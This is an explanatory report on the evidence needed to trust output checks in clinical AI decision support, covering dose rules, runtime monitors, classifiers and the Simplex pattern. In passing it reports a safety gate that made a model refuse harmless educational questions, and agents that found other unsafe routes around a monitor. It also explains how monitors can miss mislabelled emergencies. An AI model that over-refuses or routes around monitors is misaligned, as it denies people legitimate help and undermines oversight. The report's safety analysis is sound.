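# Evidential standards for scored output classifiers in clinical AI decision support

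## Output checks in clinical decision support and the evidence asked of them

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional form as software that matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and shows the clinician an assessment or a recommendation. Such software dates back to the 1970s. Many systems run on IF-THEN rules that encode expert knowledge, and Sutton and colleagues judged in 2020 that those built on machine learning were not yet widely used.

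The older systems produce short outputs in a fixed form. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US medical-device regulator, lists alerts, reminders, order sets and reference information among them. Its examples include a warning to a prescriber that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, an alert about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, and a prediction of a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. A hospital can review most of this in advance. A pharmacist can review the asthma warning just once, for example, because it was written in advance and doesn't change from patient to patient.

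Language models removed that convenience, because they write a new text for every question. The drug-reference app epocrates, which handles about 430,000 drug look-ups a day, built its business on static drug information and an interaction checker. Its newer assistant answers questions about dosing and interactions in conversational prose, according to Fierce Healthcare's *epocrates rolls out conversational AI feature to aid clinicians*. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use language models.

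### Why free text needs a check before release

A clinical model is the system whose outputs a check examines, such as an AI system that drafts medication advice. An unsafe output is one that could harm a patient if someone acted on it, under a definition fixed in advance.

How often clinical models produce unsafe outputs depends heavily on the model and the task. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 real consultations between physicians and specialists, plus 1,000 variants, and had board-certified physicians rate the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the advice left out something the patient needed.

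Other errors are made-up content that reads fluently. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which only 33% of the discharge summaries written by GPT-4 were free of errors, and 42% contained made-up content, such as follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the type of error still matters because fixed alerts cannot make it.

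One good answer from a model does not guarantee that the next will be good. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* covers an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which researchers gave models the same unsafe instruction ten times. In about a fifth of these groups of ten, the answers fell into more than one category, and some groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices. The study used prepared multiple-choice cases and does not estimate risk in working hospitals, but it suggests that a check has to examine each output individually.

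The clinician who reads the answer is the obvious person to check it. On the AI platform for pharmacists at Singapore's National University Health System, all AI results are for reference only and the pharmacist makes the final judgement, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护*. A known weakness of human review is automation bias, which FDA describes as the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. FDA notes that this tendency grows when the situation is urgent. Wu and colleagues add that high accuracy can worsen the problem, because readers of a system that is usually right may accept its errors without noticing.

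The errors can also be as small as one word. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of methotrexate in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. Typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" can cause a collapse in blood-cell counts and even death. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, points out in Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that training penalizes a language model very little for a slip of this size. This is why there is interest in checking a clinical model's output automatically before it reaches the reader.

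### Three kinds of check

In the industry, such a check is usually called a "guardrail". Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. That definition covers devices that need quite different evidence, so it helps to separate them by type.

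A **deterministic check** is a written rule, such as a maximum dose, that someone can verify against an explicit specification. Pais and colleagues describe a working set at Amazon Pharmacy, inside a system named MEDIC that drafts the directions on a prescription label. MEDIC stops if a draft

- conflicts with the pharmacy's medication database,
- contains several values for one component, such as two frequencies,
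- gives a dose without a verb,
- lacks a frequency, or
- lacks a dose for a tablet or capsule.

When a rule fires, MEDIC's fallback, or safe action, is to offer no suggestion, so a technician has to write the direction unaided.

MEDIC's ability to stop seems to have mattered more than the quality of its drafts. Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a language model they had trained on 1.5 million directions, and counted near-misses, errors that staff would have to catch before the medicine reached the patient. In the roughly 80% of cases where the rules let MEDIC proceed, the language model produced 0.58 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. Over all 1,200 prescriptions it produced 1.51 times as many, because it also wrote directions for the hard cases where MEDIC had stopped.

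Rules have an equally plain limit. A rule that demands a frequency will pass methotrexate "once daily", since "daily" is a frequency.

A **runtime monitor** is a component that watches a system in operation and triggers a fallback when a stated condition no longer holds. Some insulin pumps contain one that suspends insulin delivery when the glucose sensor reads below a preset limit. For a medication assistant, a monitor might watch the connection to the patient record and withhold all drafts, without needing to read them, while the allergy list is unavailable.

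A **scored output classifier** is a learned model that gives each output a number for how likely it is to be unsafe. If the number reaches a chosen threshold, the system blocks the output or sends it for review. *CareGuardAI* (2026) is a medical example with two scores, one for safety risk and one for hallucination. It releases an answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise refines or blocks it. On 200 test questions, the full system released 99.5% of answers, compared with 39.0% for a version without the component that controls refinement. Because the system uses its own scores to determine which answers to release, the release rate does not measure how many released answers a clinician would have judged unsafe.

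Learned classifiers are attractive because they can react to wording and to combinations of patient facts for which nobody wrote a rule, but they have no specification to be verified against. Dong and colleagues write that Llama Guard, a widely known classifier from Meta, lacks guaranteed reliability because its results depend on how well the underlying model understands the categories and predicts them.

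A score may also be least reliable on difficult cases, where it matters most. Pais and colleagues found that the confidence score of the model compared with MEDIC was "misleadingly high" on the difficult cases where that model performed badly. That score measured a drafting model's confidence in its own output. A separate classifier may do better, but that would need evidence.

### A worked example: 10,000 answers a week

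Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 medication answers a week, of which 1%, or 100, are unsafe. A scored output classifier examines every draft. It has a miss rate of 5%, meaning that it lets through 5% of the unsafe answers, and a false-alarm rate of 4%, meaning that it stops 4% of the safe ones. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A week then looks like this:

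| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 95 | 396 | 491 |
| Released | 5 | 9,504 | 9,509 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The columns give two standard measures. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of unsafe answers that the classifier stops. Here it is 95 out of 100, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of safe answers that the classifier releases. Here it is 9,504 out of 9,900, or 96%, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

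The predictive values come from the rows of the table. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, 95 out of 491, or about 19%. The negative predictive value is the share of released answers that are safe, 9,504 out of 9,509, or 99.95%. This second figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because 99% of answers would be safe without any check. The drop in unsafe answers, from 1 in 100 of those released without the check to about 1 in 1,900 with it, is a fairer measure of the benefit.

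It may seem odd that a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity is wrong in four alarms out of five. The reason is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are unsafe before any check, here 1%. Safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the safe ones swamps nearly all of the unsafe ones. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

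With the same classifier and a base rate of 10%, about 73% of alarms would be correct, but 50 unsafe answers would get through each week. With a base rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. A predictive value measured at one hospital may therefore not hold at another with a different base rate. Sutton and colleagues relay expert advice to test clinical rules for both positive and negative predictive value during development and implementation.

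The same effect makes benchmark results look better than they would in use. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested guards that read a patient profile and a prescription and return a verdict of safe or unsafe. The most accurate had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. In their data 53.2% of the scenarios are unsafe, and at that base rate about 94% of such a guard's alarms would be correct. If it had the same error rates on the assistant with 1% unsafe answers, it would stop 96 unsafe answers and 713 safe ones in every 10,000 answers, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

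No guard in their main results combined 95% sensitivity with a false-alarm rate as low as 4%. The one trained guard with a rate below 4% stopped only 87.1% of the unsafe prescriptions. Compared with these results, the figures for the classifier in the example are somewhat optimistic.

False alarms also do harm. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic pipeline with a safety gate that checked drugs against the patient's condition before the system wrote a document. Widening the gate to every type of task lowered the overall benchmark score by 13.8 percentage points, because the model began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. The test used 50 samples, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible.

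False alarms also affect how people respond to alerts. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as the mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and energy, and that can lead clinicians to override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. In the example, a reviewer would find four of every five stopped answers harmless. If tired reviewers then approved a tenth of the 95 unsafe answers that were stopped, between 14 and 15 unsafe answers a week would reach users instead of 5, with no change in the classifier.

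### What it would take to rely on the 5%

Safety engineers have a format for setting out why anyone should believe a number like this. A safety case is a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, break it into three elements:

- A **claim** is a true-or-false statement about the system. For the example: "At this hospital, the classifier releases no more than 5% of unsafe medication answers."
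- **Evidence** is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results on answers that clinicians have labelled safe or unsafe.
- An **argument** is the reasoning that connects the two. Here it has to explain why a result on the test answers should hold for the answers that the assistant will draft next month.

Researchers at Imperial College London have produced this kind of evidence for AI decision support. They had experts define safety scenarios, tested the tools on them before any clinical deployment, and compared the results with human clinicians' performance.

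Much of the evidence for a deterministic check can come from verifying the rule against its specification. A scored classifier needs far more supporting argument. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases relied on systems with precise specifications, where the same input gives the same output. AI systems often lack a stable ground truth to test against, and an outside supplier may update the underlying model without the owner having control over the change. Such an update could invalidate the 5% figure even if the classifier is unchanged, because the new clinical model may make different mistakes from those in the test.

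Relying on the 5% figure requires more evidence than watching the system run can provide. Staff see the 491 stopped answers each week and can soon tell which alarms were false. But the 5 misses are among 9,509 released answers and look like the rest, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,900 released answers, on average, to find one.

The claim needs to be worded as carefully as the errors are counted, because a measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of error in the test set. Most of the severe errors in the consultations that Wu and colleagues studied were omissions. If the same is true of medication answers, a test set made up only of wrong statements would leave out most of the severe errors. If 80 of the 100 unsafe answers were omissions, a measured miss rate of 5% would apply only to the other 20.

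## What can be proved about a deterministic check

In simple cases, an engineer can prove that a deterministic check matches its specification for every possible input, which no test on labelled answers can show. That is a good reason to prefer such a check wherever one will do the job. But people use the word "deterministic" for four properties at once, and a proof does not deliver all of them:

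- *Repeatable*: the same input always produces the same verdict.
- *Specified*: someone has written down which outputs the check must stop, precisely enough to settle any case without further judgement.
- *Verified*: there is evidence, from tests or from a proof, that the code matches the specification.
- *Complete for the hazard*: a check that matched the specification would stop every output through which the hazard could reach a patient.

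Repeatability gets the most attention and gives the least assurance. A check that releases everything is perfectly repeatable. So is a neural classifier once its developers have frozen its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the same text then goes through the same arithmetic and gets the same score. (Rounding can differ slightly between machines, which matters only for outputs that score very close to the threshold.)

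Conventional code is not always repeatable. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of events. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* describes how an operator who entered treatment data quickly could cause the machine to release a strong beam without the correct target in place. Some of the resulting injuries were fatal.

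The frozen classifier still lacks a specification of "unsafe". Its developers can specify and verify much of the software around it, including that it loads the right weights, blocks every output scoring at or above the threshold, and withholds the output if the classifier crashes. For "unsafe" itself, they have only labelled examples, which at most specify the verdict for a few thousand texts and leave every other text undecided. Researchers can also prove some facts about small frozen networks, for instance that no tiny change to a given input will flip the verdict. A network with that property may still give the wrong verdict on that input and on every tiny variation of it.

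### A dose ceiling, from specification to proof

The usual adult maximum for paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is 4,000 mg in 24 hours, and larger amounts can destroy the liver. A first attempt at a rule might be "Block any draft that recommends more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day."

Anyone who tries to program this runs into undecided cases. A draft may tell the patient to take "one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours". Most people will stay well under the limit, but the wording allows two tablets six times a day, which is 6,000 mg. Another draft may give no frequency, or recommend a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. A usable specification settles all of these:

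For each medicine that contains paracetamol, the check multiplies the largest single dose by the largest number of doses the draft allows in 24 hours. It adds up the results and withholds the draft if the total is more than 4,000 mg or if any of the numbers is missing.

Writing the specification is mostly clinical work. Frail patients and patients with liver disease may need a lower ceiling, and a check can be proved to meet a specification that ignores them and still be wrong for them.

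Testing starts at the boundary, where programming mistakes tend to occur. The code should release totals of 3,999 mg and 4,000 mg and withhold 4,001 mg. If the programmer wrote "4,000 or more" instead of "more than 4,000", the code would be wrong only at exactly 4,000 mg. Two 500 mg tablets four times a day add up to that total, so the faulty rule would withhold some of the most ordinary advice about the drug.

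Engineers also measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Coverage can show that existing code is untested, but not that necessary code is missing. Suppose a draft recommends "2 g four times a day" and the program reads the number but ignores the unit. It computes a total of 8, compares that with the limit of 4,000 mg, and releases a draft with twice the permitted dose, even though every line ran and coverage was 100%.

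Engineers can go beyond tests for a rule this small. With one medicine, single doses from 0 to 5,000 mg in whole milligrams, and 0 to 24 doses a day, there are 5,001 × 25 = 125,025 combinations. A computer can compare the code's output with the specification for all of them in about a second. Several medicines give too many combinations to try, but an engineer can use a proof tool to show that the two agree for all whole numbers. Neither method relies on a sample, so neither has sampling error. The result also still holds if the clinical model changes, whereas the 5% miss rate in the earlier example might not.

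The proof starts from numbers, however, and a draft is prose, so some component has to turn "two tablets up to four times a day" into 1,000 mg and 4. If a language model does this and misreads one draft in 200, the proven rule will do correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers in those drafts. Designers can avoid many of these errors by having the clinical model fill in dose and frequency as separate fields and generating the sentence from them. That works for a prescription label, but much less well for a conversation.

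### Tying the rule to a hazard

Medical-device makers have two standards for showing why such a rule exists and whether it works. ISO 14971 (International Organization for Standardization, 2019) sets out a process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2015), covers how to develop and maintain the software. It relies on ISO 14971 for risk management and adds some duties specific to software, such as analysing how the software could contribute to a hazardous situation and verifying the measures that control the risk.

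This tradition already includes checks on software output. IEC (2009), a technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software, includes a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine) for a control that prevents incorrect software outputs from causing harm.

In practice the manufacturer keeps a chain of linked records. jamb's *Risk Management Integration*, the documentation of a tool for keeping them, gives the order as hazard, risk control, software requirement and test. For the dose ceiling, the chain would look like this:

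1. Hazard: an adult follows the advice and takes too much paracetamol.
2. Risk control: the system withholds drafts above a daily ceiling.
3. Software requirement: the specification quoted above.
4. Tests: 3,999, 4,000 and 4,001 mg, a dose in grams, a missing frequency, two medicines that both contain paracetamol.

An auditor can follow the chain from a hazard to its test or from a test back to its hazard. This can reveal a hazard with no test, in which case nobody has shown that the control works, or a test that does not address any listed hazard.

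The software's safety class determines how much of this evidence the manufacturer must provide. Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* explains that there are three classes, A to C, based on the worst harm the software could contribute to after accounting for external controls. According to Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, manufacturers must assume when setting the class that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The institute adds that this assumption applies only to setting the class, which many manufacturers overlook. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a lower class by arguing that its code rarely fails. This makes sense for ordinary software, because an input either always triggers a given fault or never does.

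Neither standard guarantees completeness. ISO 14971 has a clause on "completeness of risk control", but the process starts from hazards the manufacturer has identified, so a hazard that nobody thought of will have no control, and nothing will show that one is missing. Another clause covers risks that arise from the controls themselves. For the ceiling, one such risk would be that a patient in severe pain gets no advice because the frequency was missing.

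IEC 62304 also does not cover validation, the step that establishes whether a device serves its intended purpose, even for devices that consist entirely of software. Verification can miss a typing error in the specification. If it gave the ceiling as 40,000 mg, the code could match it exactly and pass every test derived from it. A pharmacist reading the specification would probably catch the error at once, which is another advantage of having a specification.

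ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 are both current. ISO confirmed ISO 14971 in 2025, and Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition of IEC 62304 was still in draft and might not appear until 2029.

### Advice that overlooks a stroke

Suppose a man tells a medication assistant that he has been dropping things with his right hand since breakfast and that his wife finds him hard to understand. He asks whether his new blood-pressure tablet could be the cause. The assistant answers that tiredness is a common side effect and suggests that he mention the problem at his next appointment. Every statement in the answer may be true, and it contains no dose to check. The answer is dangerous because sudden weakness on one side with trouble speaking is a classic sign of stroke, which needs treatment within hours.

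A programmer could write a rule that if a message contains "stroke", "facial droop" or "slurred speech", the answer must tell the patient to call an ambulance. The man used none of these phrases. Adding "dropping things" to the list would catch his message, but also messages from many people with arthritis. The rule would also flag a daughter's question about a stroke her father had ten years ago. Programmers could add phrases for years, causing more false alarms with each one, and still miss the next patient who describes the same symptoms differently.

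The specification could instead state the actual goal: "Stop any answer that fails to send a patient with a possible stroke to emergency care." A neurologist could follow this instruction, but it fails as a specification for code because whoever applies it must still decide who has a possible stroke, which is the whole difficulty.

Narrower rules are still useful. For example, a rule can require the answer to include an instruction to call an ambulance if a triage nurse has ticked a box for sudden weakness on one side. An engineer can verify this rule as thoroughly as the dose ceiling. The rule covers patients for whom a nurse has already recognised the danger.

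Completeness alone is easy to get. The rule "withhold every answer" is repeatable, specified, simple to verify, and complete for every harm an answer could cause, but it is useless. Nobody knows how to write a rule that catches every overlooked stroke and still releases most of the harmless answers. A designer can narrow the device until a crude rule becomes tolerable, or keep the free text and check whatever rules can check, and there is now a real example of each approach.

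### UpDoc: a fixed dose algorithm behind a conversation

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan set by their clinician. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and a cloud application with two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the glucose targets. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and can do so by voice or text. The cloud application then computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.

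The decision summary never mentions a language model. The claim that the device uses one comes from UpDoc (2026), which announced the product in June as the first FDA-cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a law firm's alert, attributes that description to UpDoc. Another law firm's commentary, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, says that the language model handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm handles the dosing. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* draws a similar interpretation from the company's patent, whose examples place the dose logic in a clinical algorithm.

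The safety locks appear in a companion document, the summary under UpDoc's name that FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter:

- If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.
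- By default, no adjustment may change the insulin dose by more than 20% in either direction, unless the clinician sets another limit.
- Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

The lock on unlisted symptoms applies the crude rule from the stroke example. If a patient reports slurred speech and the plan does not list it, the app locks. The software does not have to recognise a stroke. This rule would stop a large share of conversations in a general medical assistant, but it is tolerable in an insulin app, which has a single purpose that can be paused whenever something unexpected comes up with fairly little disruption.

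The evidence fits the design. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the companion summary states that no clinical testing was performed, so FDA did not require any for this clearance. It accepted software documentation that traces the intended use to functions and tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity evidence, and studies showing that patients and clinicians could operate the device safely. The software testing followed IEC 62304. FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system already on the market, so its decision does not cover language models in medicine generally.

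FDA also approved a plan under which UpDoc may make certain changes without a new submission. Every change must keep what FDA calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and the updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests. The 100% requirement makes sense for a component with a specification, since any failed test is a bug. It would be hard to interpret for a scored classifier, because a realistic test set will contain some unsafe outputs that score below the threshold.

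As with the dose ceiling, the weak point is the conversion of words to numbers. Suppose a patient with a fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL, inside a typical target range of 80 to 130, says "one fifteen" and the Conversation Service records 150. From that reading, the algorithm correctly computes a dose increase the patient does not need. The 20% limit would hold the first increase on a 20-unit dose to 4 units, but three such errors in a row could raise the dose to about 35 units, unless the clinician's maximum stopped it earlier. The lock would not trigger if the service failed to record a symptom as one.

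Neither FDA document gives an error rate for this step, but the plan for future changes requires data from new input methods to match manually entered values exactly. This is the right requirement, although tests of spoken input can cover only a sample of the ways patients talk.

### Five gates around free text

Researchers at Duke University took the other route and built a rule-based supervisor for models that write freely. In a preprint of August 2026, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, describe a system that requires the clinical model to fill in a "safety card" along with each answer. The card has seven fields, including the type of action the answer takes (from general education up to treatment and diagnosis), the model's confidence, and any required information that is missing. Fifteen fixed rules, grouped into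 five gates, then examine the answer and the card:

- The schema gate checks that the card has the right format.
- The authority gate stops treatment recommendations and diagnoses from going directly to patients. It also searches the text for doses or prescribing language that do not fit the declared type of action.
- The completeness gate stops a treatment recommendation when the card lists missing information, and requires escalation for some low-confidence answers.
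- The tool gate compares the patient identifier in any record look-up with that of the current patient, and blocks the output at once if they differ.
- The metamorphic gate compares answers to paired versions of a case. Removing information, for example, should not make the advice more specific. It works only where such pairs exist.

If an answer breaks a rule that allows repair, the supervisor sends it back to the model with instructions, at most twice, and then escalates.

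The largest test ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on 2,935 scenarios that the researchers built from 645 real encounters at three hospital sites. They scored each setting twice. With handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated answer. Without handoff, they scored the original answer as if it had reached the user. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the scored output broke a rule.

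| Setting | With handoff | Without handoff |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Block on a violation | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Repair, then escalate | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Repair with structured prompts | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Zero violations in 2,935 scenarios mainly shows that the supervisor enforces its own rules. The measure counts violations of those rules, and with handoff a harmless fixed message replaces any answer the supervisor catches breaking them. This makes a zero likely but not guaranteed, since up to 4% of outputs still broke a rule in smaller tests on five models. How low a true violation rate the zeros can support is a separate statistical question. The handoff consisted only of the message and involved no clinician, so the study did not measure whether a fallback to a clinician would have worked.

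Without handoff, the rate of rule-breaking depended heavily on the model. In the smaller tests, with repair switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 0.0% and 1.5% of scenarios on the two test sets, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 79.5% and 61.0%. Fewer than 10% of Qwen's repairs succeeded, because the repair step needs a valid card and Qwen often produced malformed ones. With handoff, Qwen's rate fell to between 3% and 4%, but the system released only 21.5% of its answers on one test set and 39.0% on the other.

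Much of what the rules measure is formatting. When Wu and colleagues at Duke fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on safety examples, its unsupervised violation rate on one benchmark rose from 12.7% to 51.0%. They traced the rise to broken formatting in the cards and judged the clinical reasoning intact. After they added 400 formatting examples to the training data, the rate dropped to 4.7%. Because formatting can change the violation rate this much, the rate is a poor guide to how dangerous the advice is.

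Another benchmark, HealthBench Hard, shows the same gap between following the rules and answering well. It has 1,000 physician-written conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against a separate rubric. With repair and handoff, the small Llama model had 0.0% violations, but its rubric scores were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1. Although the researchers reasonably attribute the low scores to the small model, the rules still allowed the weak answers.

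In the smallest but most informative part of the study, one emergency physician who did not know the supervisor's verdicts reviewed 50 outputs from the 70B model in the setting with repair. Of the 30 outputs the supervisor had released, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful (16.7%, 95% interval 7.3% to 33.6%). Two of the five were catastrophic in severity. The errors were misread laboratory results, an unsuitable drug recommendation, and a missed acute neurological presentation, a category that includes stroke.

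The authority gate can pass an answer that misses an emergency. It requires an answer that escalates to contain one of 14 phrases for telling the patient to seek care, but it applies this rule only if the clinical model has labelled its own answer as an escalation. A model that fails to detect the emergency will label the answer as something milder, report high confidence and list nothing as missing. The card is then well formed and consistent with the text, so every rule passes. The rules are specified and repeatable, but verifying them would not catch this error because it lies outside what they specify.

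It is much less certain how common such errors are. The supervisor released about 2,876 of the 2,935 outputs in this setting. If the 30 released outputs in the review were typical, about 480 of all those released would be potentially harmful, with an interval of about 210 to 970. A second physician might have rated some of the five differently, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors. For the 20 intercepted cases, the physician saw only the fixed message, rated none as harmful, and marked all 20 as missing critical information. The study therefore cannot establish how many of the withheld answers were dangerous, or the supervisor's miss rate or false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues at Duke call the review exploratory and state that passing all the rules does not guarantee clinical correctness.

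They also tried adding a scored classifier, a logistic regression they call a critic, which they trained on 12,376 records to route risky outputs before the repair step. On held-out cases it reached an AUROC of 0.632, below their target of 0.70. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen risky output above a randomly chosen one that is not risky, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixed coefficients made the critic as repeatable as the rules but did not improve its accuracy.

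The critic added no benefit once the repair step used structured prompts, and the researchers recommend leaving it out. That is reasonable for this critic, but the result is only weak evidence against scored classifiers in general, because the critic was a simple model and the main measure was again the rate of rule violations. The rules had already brought that rate to zero in the large test with handoff, so a better critic could have flagged all five harmful answers the physician found without improving it.

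## Runtime monitors and the independence of checks

The Duke supervisor released some answers that a physician rated as potentially harmful, and any single check will have gaps. Adding another check helps to the extent that it catches outputs the first one misses. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades in aircraft and nuclear plants, usually by pairing a component that is too complex to verify with one that is simple enough to verify.

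### The Simplex pattern

A Simplex architecture lets a system use a component that nobody can verify. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software safely. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) describes the principle that an advanced controller may operate only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A variant called Black-Box Simplex works for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is usual with a supplier's language model.

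Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must not cross an airport boundary. With a Simplex design, each cycle goes like this:

1. The network proposes a steering command.
2. A simple monitor computes the distance to the boundary.
3. A switch passes the command to the motors if the distance is at least 15 metres. If the distance is smaller, or the monitor gives no result, the switch hands control to the fallback.
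4. The fallback brakes and holds the drone in place.

The 15 metres cover the drone's braking distance and the distance it can travel between checks. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, decelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor runs twice a second, the drone can travel another 5 metres before the next check. If the monitor triggered only when the drone reached the boundary, it would detect every violation too late to prevent it.

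The developer does not have to prove that the network flies well. The burden of proof moves to the other parts:

| Part | In a medication assistant | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | The clinical model | None of its outputs can bypass the switch |
| Monitor | A dose ceiling, or a watch on the connection to the patient record | The condition is enough to prevent the hazard, the code matches it, and the inputs are sound |
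| Switching rule | Withhold the draft if a check fails | It acts in time and treats a missing result as a failure |
| Fallback | Withhold the draft and call a clinician | It is safe in every situation that can trigger it |

Timing is easier with text, because the system can hold a draft until every check has finished. Choosing a safe fallback is harder. In the consultations that Wu and colleagues studied, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so withholding an answer is safe only if someone else attends to the patient soon. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, accounts for this need in a proposed "Runtime Assurance Contract", a formal policy for deciding when an AI system may act. If the policy requires human review and no qualified reviewer can meet the deadline, the system must defer or stop, and may never treat the missing review as approval.

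Aviation has a standard for this pattern, ASTM International's F3269. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended the standard to aircraft systems generally. It applies to functions too complex to assure by conventional means. The developer surrounds such a function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and must assure these parts to a level that matches the hazard.

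Functional safety, the discipline behind industrial shutdown systems and car brakes, has less settled documents on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between using a conventional safety function to guard an AI system and using AI inside the safety function itself. It also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods would suffice. A dose ceiling that checks a language model's drafts is a conventional safety function, whereas a scored classifier that blocks unsafe drafts puts AI inside the safety function and leaves the developer with much more to justify.

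The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and would contain requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, so developers should check its status before citing it.

Researchers have also started to apply runtime monitors to language models. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes treating the model as an opaque component and checking only its observable behaviour against formal constraints. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. However, the guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

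In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A medication assistant that redrafts a blocked answer could likewise swap an excessive dose of one drug for an unsuitable drug. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and this finding comes from a single study of customer-service style transactions.

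### Choosing the condition to monitor

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two aircraft incidents in which a monitor worked perfectly but checked for the wrong thing.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system took its commands from whichever it rated healthier. The chosen computer gave correct commands but had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate component detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

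They recommend monitoring properties that come directly from the system's safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between tanks, instead of the detailed requirements of individual components, because every component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft runs out of usable fuel. By the same reasoning, checking that the clinical model has filled in all seven fields of a safety card is a poor substitute for checking that a patient with stroke symptoms gets emergency care, although the first check is much easier to write.

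The other incident involved an Airbus A300 in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as faulty data, but the plane was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. A medication assistant could fail in the same way if it treated extreme laboratory values as data errors and withheld its advice, since some of the sickest patients really do have extreme values.

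### A monitor learned from past behaviour

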